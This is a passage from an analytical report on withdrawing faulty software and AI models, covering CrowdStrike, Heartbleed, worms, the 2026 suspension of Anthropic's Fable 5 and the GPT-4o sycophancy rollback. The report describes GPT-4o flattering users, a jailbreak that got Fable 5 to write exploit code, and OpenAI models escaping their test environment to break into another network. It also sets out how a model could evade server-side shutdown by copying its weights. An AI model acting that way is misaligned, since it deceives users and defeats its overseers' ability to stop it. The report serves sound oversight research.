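Withdrawing the file protected the computers that had been offline during those 78 minutes. It didn't help computers that kept crashing whenever they started, because they couldn't stay on long enough to download a correction. Somebody usually had to go to each of these computers, start it in a limited mode that didn't load the sensor, and delete the file. BitLocker, the Windows feature that encrypts a disk, made this harder because a technician might need a separate recovery key for each machine. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help.

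CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July. According to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of its Windows sensors were online again by late on 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. Reaching 97% took almost six days after the faulty update, over a hundred times as long as it took to withdraw the file.

CrowdStrike calculated these percentages by comparing the number of sensors online with the number before the update. That earlier number included computers that never received the file, so the percentages don't measure the share of crashed computers repaired. If half of all sensors had crashed, the last 3% of the total would have been 6% of the crashed machines. The number online also normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the 99% figure can't show whether a few tens of thousands of computers were still broken or none were.

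Withdrawing a file at its source doesn't always undo its effects. The recovery took a long time because the file had disabled the channel that CrowdStrike would have used to replace it. Tesla could roll back its driving software within about a day in 2021 because the faulty cars could still receive updates.

CrowdStrike has since promised to send such files to a small group of computers first. If that group had been 1% of the computers that crashed, and CrowdStrike had noticed the problem just as quickly, the file would have disabled about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The other 99%, however, would wait longer for protection against a new attack.

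### Heartbleed, scanned every eight hours

CrowdStrike published only two data points on its recovery. Researchers can track recovery in much more detail when anyone can test machines for the fault over the internet, as they could with Heartbleed.

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a software library that many websites use to encrypt their connections. It let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and the secret keys that protect the site's traffic. The OpenSSL project announced the flaw and released a corrected version on 7 April 2014, but each server's operator had to install it.

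Two days later, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues began scanning for servers that still had the flaw, and they reported the results in *The Matter of Heartbleed*. Their test message showed whether a server was vulnerable without reading private data. They repeatedly tested the million most popular websites and, every eight hours, a new random 1% of public internet addresses. Between 9 April and 4 June, the vulnerable share of popular sites with encrypted connections fell from 11.5% to 3.1%. Among all servers offering such connections, it fell from 6.0% to 1.9%.

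The remaining share depends heavily on the starting point. Many operators had installed the fix before the first scan, so the researchers could only estimate that between 24% and 55% of the popular encrypted sites were vulnerable when OpenSSL announced the flaw. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Starting point, popular sites | Vulnerable at the start | Remaining share, 9 April | Remaining share, 4 June |
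|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, high estimate | 55% | 21% | 6% |
| Announcement, low estimate | 24% | 48% | 13% |
| First scan | 11.5% | 100% | 27% |

On either estimate, the number of vulnerable sites at least halved in the first two days. After about two weeks it almost stopped falling.

The Swiss company Kudelski Security (2014) independently scanned every public address on four consecutive days. It counted 1.76 million vulnerable servers on 10 April, or 6.0% of about 29.6 million, and 1.47 million on 13 April, or 5.0%. Its first count is consistent with Durumeric and colleagues' estimate of 2.0 million the day before, which suggests that their 1% sample of addresses was reasonably accurate.

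The 100 most popular sites were all safe within 48 hours. But two days after the announcement, ten networks, most of them belonging to hosting companies or cloud providers, had 57% of all the vulnerable servers, although they had less than 9% of the servers with encrypted connections. When a few of these companies updated their machines on 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share across the whole internet dropped from 4.6% to 2.6% in a day. A slow recovery can therefore be due to a handful of organisations.

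By 24 April, 56% of the servers still vulnerable were embedded devices, such as printers, firewalls and security cameras. Their administrators probably had no way to fix many of them at the time.

The researchers also tested whether contacting operators helps. They found email addresses for 4,648 operators of vulnerable servers, excluding embedded devices, and randomly divided them into two groups. Eight days after the first group was emailed lists of their vulnerable machines, 39.5% had fixed at least one, compared with 26.8% of the group that had not yet been emailed. The random division makes this better evidence than the pilot projects on car recall letters, although operators counted as having responded even if they fixed only one of many servers. All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey already knew about Heartbleed, so the list of machines was probably more useful to them than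 the warning. They most often said they hadn't fixed the servers because they didn't directly control them or had missed them in their own checks.

To make a stolen key useless, a site had to replace its security certificate and secret key as well as correct the software. Within a month, operators had corrected 73% of the popular sites that were vulnerable on 9 April but had replaced the certificates of only 10%, and 14% of those replacements reused the old key. About 91% of the sites therefore still had their old keys, and anyone who had copied one before the correction could still impersonate that site. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before it was announced, but attempts began within a day of the announcement.

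When a test timed out, the scanner recorded the server as safe, so the scans missed between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable servers. The final figure of 1.9% should therefore be nearer 2.1%. The error makes little difference to the share of initially vulnerable servers that remained vulnerable, because the first scan had the same problem. Servers behind firewalls are a greater source of uncertainty, since no outside scan can reach them and their owners may be quicker or slower to update than others.

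### Half-lives and the last tenth

Security researchers often summarise these curves with a half-life, the time it takes for the number of uncorrected machines to halve. If the half-life h stays constant, the remaining share after time t is:

R(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

From 104 million scans in 2008, the security company Qualys estimated that the average half-life of a flaw, the time it takes for the number of affected machines to halve, was about 30 days. At that rate, 10% of the machines would still have the flaw after 100 days, and 1% after 200 days. But Qualys also found that flaws persist almost indefinitely, so the rate must slow down.

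Network scans usually can't measure how long faulty versions of web browsers or document readers stay in use, because these programs don't accept outside connections. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) instead used records from 8.4 million Windows computers whose owners had Symantec security software and had agreed to share data. The researchers used records of program files installed between 2008 and 2012 to work out when each computer received fixes for 1,593 flaws in ten common applications.

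Some computers disappeared from the records before anyone had updated them. Counting them as updated would overstate the speed of the recovery, and counting them as never updated would understate it. The researchers used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method in medical research, to include each computer only until its last report.

The table gives their results for five of the applications. The times are medians across updates.

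| Application | Days to correct 50% of computers | Days to correct 90% | Updates that reached 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 15 | 246 | 93% |
| Firefox | 36 | 179 | 39% |
| Word | 79 | 799 | 50% |
| Adobe Reader | 188 | 219 | 13% |
| Flash Player | 247 | 689 | 5% |

Nearly all Chrome updates reached 90% during the study, but most Firefox updates did not. Firefox's median time to 90% is shorter than Chrome's only because the median leaves out updates that did not reach 90% in that time.

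Patching slowed considerably even for Chrome, which updated itself automatically throughout the study. If the half-life had stayed at 15 days, patching would have reached 90% in 50 days, about a fifth of the time it actually took. Tesla's Autopilot recall slowed in much the same way.

An earlier study of web traffic found that 97% of active copies of Chrome were updated within 21 days. Nappa and colleagues found that patching 95% of vulnerable computers took 447 days. Both findings can be right, because the earlier study counted only copies that people were using to browse the web, while Nappa and colleagues also counted copies that people had installed and forgotten. Counting only active copies can understate the danger, because Nappa and colleagues showed that an attacker could sometimes exploit an old copy even when the owner normally used an updated one.

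Automatic updating helped, though less than one might expect. Across the applications, patching half of the computers took an average of 27 days with silent updates and 41 days with manual ones. For Flash Player, it took 107 and 158 days. The researchers compared versions released before and after each maker introduced silent updates, so other changes over those years could explain some of the improvement. The type of user seemed to matter at least as much. Among people with security analysis tools installed, half of the computers were patched within 18 days, compared with 45 days for all users, but there were only 369 people in that group.

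A corrected computer can also become vulnerable again. Installing a printer, for example, may add an old version of Adobe Reader so that the owner can read the manual. Nappa and colleagues recorded only the first time each computer received a corrected version, so their curves leave out these cases. The true share of computers still vulnerable was probably somewhat higher than the curves suggest.

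### Conficker after its makers lost control

Conficker, a worm, or self-copying malicious program, began spreading between Windows computers in November 2008. Almost nobody wanted it, unlike Chrome and Adobe Reader, which their users wanted to keep and have work properly. Conficker's makers did not intend to recall it.

Each computer infected with Conficker regularly tried to contact a changing list of web addresses for instructions. In early 2009, a group of companies and researchers called the Conficker Working Group began to register or block those addresses before the makers could use them to send instructions. Infected computers then contacted the defenders' servers, which sent no instructions but recorded every attempt, so the defenders could count the infections.

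The group mostly succeeded, but it made small errors twice in March 2009. The makers regained access to some of the computers and gave them a new version that could also receive updates from other infected machines. In April they used it to promote fake antivirus software, which nearly a million people bought.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed the defenders' records up to September 2014. The worm didn't need instructions to spread, so the number of infected computers kept growing after the defenders cut off its makers in early 2009, until about the end of 2010. Infections then fell by 37% a year in the median country, a half-life of about 18 months. At that rate, around 18% of the peak would have been left in September 2014, and it would take almost ten years from the peak to get down to 1%.

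Nearly a million computers were still infected with Conficker when the study appeared. DomainTools reported more than 700,000 infected addresses almost seven years after the worm was discovered. The decline was slow partly because Conficker switched off Windows updates and blocked access to popular security websites. Like CrowdStrike's faulty file, it damaged the channel that would normally have delivered a repair.

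Several countries, including Germany, Australia and Japan, had national programmes that worked with internet providers to notify people whose computers were infected and help clean the machines. The researchers found no sign that Conficker disappeared faster in those countries than elsewhere. They suggest that some providers may have ignored the infections because the worm's makers had abandoned it. The Heartbleed emails may have worked better because they went to professionals who faced an active threat.

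The researchers argued that ignoring Conficker was a mistake because a computer that still had it was probably open to other malware. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more recent and dangerous program, also appeared in the Conficker records. The overlap fell to 6% when the researchers compared the lists day by day to reduce errors from changing addresses.

Changing addresses can seriously inflate all such counts. The Conficker records contain 223 million different internet addresses for 2009, many times the number of infected computers. In Germany, a home connection typically got a new address every 24 hours, so one computer could look like seven in a week. The researchers used the average number of addresses per hour, which misses computers that are switched off but allows a fairer comparison between countries. When many computers share one address, the count is too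 low. The researchers left out India because its internet providers used shared addresses so widely.

### Mozi after the kill switch

Conficker's slow decline had causes other than old versions of Windows. *MoZombie*, a 2026 study by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, found a similarly slow decline in Mozi, a malicious program that infects devices such as home routers and video recorders. Each infected device stores a copy of Mozi and passes it on. The devices exchange instructions directly with one another, so there is no central server to shut down.

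In late 2023, somebody, possibly Mozi's makers or the Chinese authorities, sent the infected devices a kill switch, a program that removed Mozi and took its place. In 2025, the researchers still counted an average of 12,501 infected devices a day, although many people had described the kill switch as a complete takedown. That is about 74% of the roughly 17,000 in an earlier study from 2022, but the two studies used different methods. The counts also don't show how many devices the kill switch cleaned at the time, because some could have been infected again since.

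Reinfection seems to be common. The average infection that the researchers observed lasted 49 hours, and half lasted less than about 10 hours, but the total number stayed fairly steady. If a total is steady, the number of new infections per day must be roughly the total divided by the average duration in days:

12,501 ÷ 2.03 ≈ 6,100 new infections a day

This is probably too high, since some infections would have begun before the researchers first saw them or continued after they last did. Still, a half-life is of little use when new infections replace those that end. Removing Mozi from every device once would work only if no copy survived to reinfect the others, or if owners also fixed the flaws that let it in.

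More devices can also become infected years later. In September 2025, infections in Pakistan rose sharply, and the number of infected addresses at one internet provider went from 4 to 1,014. Mozi hadn't changed, so the researchers suspect that people had connected more old, insecure devices. They saw no new instructions from Mozi's makers during the study, but warn that the makers could still revive the network.

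### Deleting PlugX from other people's computers

In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted a version of the malicious program PlugX from computers across the country. It let hackers control infected Windows computers and steal information from them. According to the department's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the Chinese government had paid a hacking group known as Mustang Panda to develop this version.

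In September 2023, the French cybersecurity company Sekoia discovered the server that controlled the infected computers, and French police had taken over the hackers' infrastructure by July 2024, Courthouse News reported. PlugX included a self-delete function that investigators could use to make each copy erase its own files and stop running. The FBI first tested the commands to make sure they didn't interfere with a computer's legitimate functions or collect its contents.

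The FBI also needed a court's permission, because the computers belonged to people who hadn't asked for help and mostly didn't know about the infection. It obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. The warrants let it delete PlugX only from computers in the United States. According to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*, the FBI didn't tell owners beforehand because the hackers might have found out and changed the program. The Record reported that the court also let the government delay announcing the operation until January. The FBI then began notifying owners through their internet providers.

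Deletion was probably quick on each computer that received the command, but about 11 months passed between the discovery of the server and the first warrant. The American part of the operation lasted almost five more months.

Owners lost nothing when the FBI deleted the malware, so it faced little resistance. The last people with a Galaxy Note 7, by contrast, were still using their phones. A court might be less willing to authorise deleting a program that people had deliberately installed, and those people could install it again.

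The operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 "computers and networks", but the Justice Department doesn't say how many were infected to begin with, so nobody can calculate what share remained infected. Computers that stayed offline throughout would have kept their copies, and the deletion didn't stop hackers from reinfecting cleaned ones.

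## Withdrawals of AI models that the developer runs

A developer can stop a hosted model without touching its users' computers, because each request goes to a server that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and the server can refuse it. The FBI needed warrants to delete PlugX because that program was on computers that belonged to other people.

Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is the best-documented stop of this kind. Anthropic cut off access less than five hours after the US government's order, but getting permission to bring Fable 5 back took more than two weeks.

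### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud partners, told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, which he did the same day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

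The discovery may have been less accidental than that. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials. The government learned of the jailbreak within two days of Fable 5's release. Before the release, Anthropic, the US and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards.

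On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export-control powers, whose scope lawyers dispute, to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Because it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, the company disabled both models for everyone.

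A server can sort requests only by information it has, such as the customer's account, the model requested and the user's approximate location. A few weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off one telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly did so. Cutting off one customer is easy because the customer has an account. Anthropic could not look up users' nationality, and the directive threatened criminal and civil penalties, so blocking too many people was much safer for the company than blocking too few.

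### Had Anthropic refused to act?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to pull its latest model.

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it didn't describe. According to Nolan, a source familiar with the company said Anthropic had received no earlier warning of such a threat.

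The two sides disagree about how early the warning came and how specific it was. Even by the Anthropic source's account, the models were still online when the 90 minutes ran out at about 2:30 p.m. When the formal directive arrived almost three hours later, Anthropic was still arguing that the finding didn't justify a withdrawal. An official might reasonably call that a refusal, even if the company saw it as a discussion.

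They also disagreed about the jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said this had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. After further tests, it acknowledged that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, but said that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could do the same.

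According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks disputed that the bypass was minor, arguing that one that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to describe as anything but serious. The same article cites a Semafor report that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic said that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

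Anthropic's comparison with other models is the most specific evidence either side has made public, and it favours the company. Anthropic also shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to the findings. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the government may have had intelligence it couldn't publish. Even if the company was right and the withdrawal was a false alarm, it is just as useful for measuring how quickly a developer can stop a model.

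### The evening of 12 June

The programmer Simon Willison wrote a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute to find out when it would stop answering. He published the results in a post with the same title as Anthropic's statement (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). The monitoring site Pulsetic kept a copy of Anthropic's official notice (Pulsetic, 2026, *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593*), and another site, Pingoru, kept a copy of one from Amazon's cloud business, AWS (Pingoru, 2026, *Amazon Web Services incident*).

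| Eastern time | Event | Time since the directive |
|---|---|---|
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the directive | 0 |
| 8:50 p.m. (probably) | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:01 p.m. | Willison can still use Fable 5 | 3 h 40 min |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 4 h 5 min |
| 9:57 p.m. | Willison's script gets its last answer | 4 h 36 min |
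| 9:59 p.m. | Anthropic's server refuses the next request | 4 h 38 min |

The copy of the status page gives no time zone, so the time of the notice is uncertain. If the page used UTC, as such pages often do, Anthropic announced the suspension more than an hour before Willison lost access. The time of an official notice may therefore not show when a model stopped, much as the filing date of a robotaxi recall does little to show when the cars got their update.

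Willison's access ended within about a minute, so most of the four and a half hours probably went to tasks other than cutting off access. Anthropic had to work out what the directive required and write to customers and partners. It may also have still been trying to change officials' minds, since Axios reports that Amodei and other executives kept talking to them after learning that the controls were coming. Some of the time that appears to have been spent carrying out the withdrawal was therefore probably spent deciding what to do.

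Less is documented about the partner clouds. AWS's notice covered all users in all regions, but it doesn't establish exactly when access ended. GitHub suspended Fable 5 the same day in its Copilot coding assistant, which had offered the model since its release, according to an editor's note by GitHub (2026). Vercel, which passes customers' requests on to many developers' models, also suspended Fable 5 for all users and said it didn't know "if or when" access would return (Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*). Microsoft's cloud lost the model too, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026).

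### How a server refuses a request

A request to a hosted model includes the model's name and a key that identifies the customer. A server at the edge of the developer's system checks the key, looks up the name and passes the request to machines that hold the model's weights in memory. Those machines generate the answer and send it back through the same server.

Engineers can withdraw the model without deleting the weights or switching off the machines. They change the entry for its name so that the first server returns an error. The error that Willison received is consistent with this. It contained a notice that Fable 5 was not available, a recommendation for another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, and a link to the company's statement, so a server was still running and was set up to reject his request.

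Engineers have to copy such a change to every server that receives requests, which usually takes minutes. Partner clouds add time because they have their own servers, and AWS's notice suggests that Anthropic had to ask AWS to act. Every partner named above complied, but a partner that objected, as Verizon did over the Galaxy Note 7, could have delayed the withdrawal.

Withdrawing a model that runs on the developer's servers should cut off all users at once. Nobody can use a hosted model without a network connection, whereas a Tesla that is offline can still drive without its update. Even people with stolen logins have to go through the servers. According to Tom's Hardware, unauthorised outsiders used information from a data breach to reach an earlier, restricted version of Mythos in April, and they too would lose access if the servers blocked all requests.

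The evidence that the remaining share fell to zero is weaker than the argument that it should have. Willison tested one account on one service, and Anthropic has not published how many requests, if any, got through after 9:59 p.m.

### What happened to running agents

Many customers use a model through an agent, a program that calls the model repeatedly and uses each answer to choose its next action, such as editing a file or running a test. When the server starts rejecting requests, the agent can finish the action it has begun but gets no instructions for the next one.

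Open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, according to *Suspending Fable 5 access*, and new sessions in Anthropic's own products started on the customer's default model or on Opus 4.8. The State of AI also reports that running sessions failed. A programmer whose agent stops halfway through changing code can usually review the changes and undo them. An agent that is moving money or controlling equipment might stop at a much worse point, and Anthropic could not tell from its servers which tasks were safe to interrupt. The accounts of that evening don't mention any serious damage, but the model had been available for only three days, so few customers are likely to have given it tasks that couldn't be safely interrupted.

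Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. GitHub's note lists Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 among those that customers could still use. This reduced the disruption for customers, but it also limited what the withdrawal stopped. Customers can set up their software to switch to a second model when the first one fails, and the agent then continues with the same task and permissions. That is fine if the danger lies in the withdrawn model's abilities, but if somebody has given the agent a harmful task that a weaker model can also do, withdrawing one model may only slow the agent down.

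### Bringing the models back

By 16 June, talks between Anthropic and the government had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Press accounts suggested that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts think are impossible with current methods.

The government first relented for Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. On 26 June it allowed more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, to use the model, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. Anthropic described the group as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had been able to use Mythos earlier in the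 month. Many of them probably had to wait longer.

Releasing the less restricted model first made sense because Anthropic could name every organisation that would have it, and the government could check the list. With Fable 5, both had to rely on safeguards that would hold against anyone who signed up.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day and promised to restore it on partner clouds as quickly as possible. The Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod confirmed on 1 July that Fable 5 was working again on AWS (*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). The broader group of Mythos partners, including those abroad, was still waiting for approval when Anthropic announced Fable 5's return.

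Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days, more than 90 times as long as it took to switch off. Anthropic spent part of that time training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and passes them to Opus 4.8.

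If this classifier had been ready on 12 June, Anthropic could have offered the government a fix that left most of the model's uses intact. Without the classifier, the company's only options that afternoon were to leave the model running or withdraw it. It had no equivalent of the older A320 software that airlines could reinstall.

The government could also switch the models off again. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Those commitments were to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on future models.

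### What the withdrawal left in place

The withdrawal ended public access to the models but evidently left their weights in storage. When Vercel restored access on 1 July, it described Fable 5 as the same model available in June, with updated classifiers (Zheng, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*). Keeping the weights made it possible to reverse a stop that may have been a mistake, but anyone with access to them could have run the model during the suspension.

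Anthropic announced that it was disabling the models for customers. The directive did not forbid the company's American employees to use them, and whether they did is not public. To stop a model completely, a government would also have to order the developer to stop using it internally, and would need a way to check that it had.

The withdrawal also could not take back what the models had already produced. Anyone who had used Fable 5 to write a program or find a security flaw on 10 June still had the result on 13 June. The Semafor report about a China-linked group raised the possibility of distillation, in which somebody trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Somebody who loses access can't collect more answers but can still use those already collected.

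Anthropic kept all of Fable 5's prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect misuse, which it did not do for its other models in GitHub Copilot. A developer can use such records to trace what a dangerous model did and for whom, and then warn the people affected. Anthropic would have had until about the second week of July to do this for the model's first three days.

### Earlier stops by OpenAI and Chinese companies, and in Italy

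On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its ChatGPT chatbot. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI writes that by Sunday 27 April it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, as a quick partial remedy. On Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

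The rollback took several times as long as the Fable 5 withdrawal, although OpenAI also controlled the servers. A rollback has to keep the service running, so engineers must move traffic to the older version without overloading it. Refusing requests takes much less preparation. OpenAI could also have detected the problem sooner. Before the release, some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because its other tests and a trial with users looked good.

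In the Chinese case, companies restricted working features to prevent cheating. More than 13 million students registered for the national university entrance exam in June 2025, and a student with a hidden phone could have photographed a question and asked a chatbot for the answer. Bloomberg reported that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended image recognition during exam hours, while Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao refused to answer questions about exam papers. Competing companies can evidently disable the same function at the same time when they know the date months ahead and lose little by cooperating. In an emergency, they would not have that notice and would stand to lose more.

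Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data on 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The authority also objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy by the next day and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy information and an age check.

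OpenAI could limit that stop to Italy because an internet address roughly reveals where a user is. But people could get round the block with a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered, while the use of tools for evading internet blocks rose. Users could not get round Anthropic's withdrawal this way because it applied in every country.

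| Case | Detection | Decision | Execution | Time until service returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Up to 2 days from release | About a day | Under 5 hours | About 18 days for Fable 5 |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About 2 days | Up to a day | About 24 hours | OpenAI went back to the older version |
| Image recognition in China, June 2025 | None needed | Before the exam | In place for exam hours | After the exam |
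| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Within 10 days of the data leak | Included in the 10 days | By the next day | 4 weeks |

Carrying out the withdrawal took about a day or less in every case where somebody had to react to a problem. The detection times look shorter than they should, because each is counted from a release or an incident that people were already watching. The Italian authority, for example, acted four months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, on practices that it considered unlawful from the start. The cases also cover only withdrawals that became news. Developers may often remove a faulty feature without telling anyone, and they may also leave one running because nobody outside has noticed it.

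### Customers who don't want the model to stop

OpenAI reversed a withdrawal in August 2025 with no regulator involved. When it released GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o and others because they had grown attached to its personality. Within about a day, chief executive Sam Altman said paying users would get the model back, and they soon did. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. By the company's own count, only 0.1% of users were still choosing it on a given day.

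OpenAI had complete technical control over GPT-4o in August and still couldn't make the withdrawal last. Users might have accepted the withdrawal more readily if the company had presented it as an urgent safety measure, which it did not. But the case shows that users can come to depend on a model with known faults, since they had seen GPT-4o at its most sycophantic only a few months earlier.

Fable 5's customers also organised quickly. Two days after the withdrawal, more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift its ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Some had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems before attackers could. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*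 (2026) notes that a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. In Britain, a member of parliament said hospitals had been using Fable 5.

It's hard to tell whether this pressure brought the models back sooner. The Commerce Department attributed their return to Anthropic's new safeguards and commitments. But the first organisations to regain access were those with the strongest case that they needed it, which is consistent with the government taking dependence seriously.

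All this followed the loss of a model that most customers had been able to use for only three days and could replace with another from the same company. If a developer had to stop a model that hospitals and banks had relied on for two years, or all its models at once, both the pressure and the harm from stopping would be far greater. O'Brien and colleagues' warning that a shutdown could cause deaths in some industries would then apply more strongly. Developers also have their own reasons to delay a shutdown. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing shortly before the directive, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) suggests that the risk of another shutdown could interfere with the listing.

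The most powerful customers may try to prevent developers from shutting down the AI systems they use. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, a US national security memorandum from June 2026 requires that no company be able, by contract or other means, to disable an AI system that the country's forces depend on for their missions. The article points out that the US government made Anthropic do to allied governments what the memorandum is meant to prevent anyone from doing to the United States. An army has good reason to stop suppliers from switching off its systems during an operation, but a developer that discovered a dangerous fault in such a system would then need the army's agreement to shut it down.

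Foreign governments drew a similar conclusion from the withdrawal. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a country that depends on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". Five US senators warned in a letter that customers would plan around the risk of sudden restrictions, perhaps by adopting Chinese models, many of which anyone can download (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). A government that stops hosted models too freely could therefore end up with fewer models that it can stop.

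### Models that never leave the company

A developer could avoid some of these problems by not releasing a dangerous model. But a model can also do harm while only its developer is using it. That risk remains after a model is withdrawn from customers, unless the developer stops using it too.

According to the senators' letter, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation in July 2026 and broke into another company's network, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI could not have prevented this by refusing customers' requests, because no customer had made one.

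That incident is also closer than any of the withdrawals above to the situation that most worries safety researchers. No known withdrawal has involved a model acting against its operator. Fable 5, GPT-4o and the Chinese chatbots did nothing to stay in service, and the people who wanted to keep them running were customers and executives. Refusing requests at the server works only if the model runs nowhere else and the developer's engineers still control the server. A model that had copied its weights to another computer would keep running there, and one that had gained control of the developer's systems might be able to undo the change or hide that it was still running. The times in the table cover only software that stayed where its developer had put it.

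## AI models that others have downloaded

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because every customer's request went through a server that could refuse it. A person who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it on their own computer, where the developer can't see or refuse their requests.

A few companies have tried to take back a model after people had downloaded it. In the best-known cases, copies stayed available.

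### Why an open-weight model has no control channel

To run an open-weight model, someone loads its numbers into a computer's memory and uses a separate program to compute an output from them and an input. Many such programs are free, and the download page for *GLM-5.3*, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), includes ready-made commands for using them. None of this requires contact with the developer, so the model works just as well on a computer with no network connection.

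Permission that expires unless renewed could stop a phone or a bus that never connects, but it would do little to stop a downloaded model. The model's weights are a file of numbers, which can't check a clock or contact a server. The program that runs the file could, but users can replace it with one that doesn't. A developer could train the model to refuse requests after a certain date, but the model would have the date only if the software supplied it, and further training could remove the refusal. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that people with access to the weights can often reverse trained refusals easily. Stripping out GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing, according to a November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second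 US House committee.

Copies are also exact and quick to make. A model with 3 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), stored at four bits each, takes up about 1.5 terabytes. That fits on an ordinary external drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in about three hours and 20 minutes.

A hosting site can find exact copies of a model by comparing each file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, with the original's. But changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, so this check misses derivative models. The chairmen of the two House committees write that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They consider such derivatives much harder to trace than a piece of equipment.

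### What a developer or hosting site can still do

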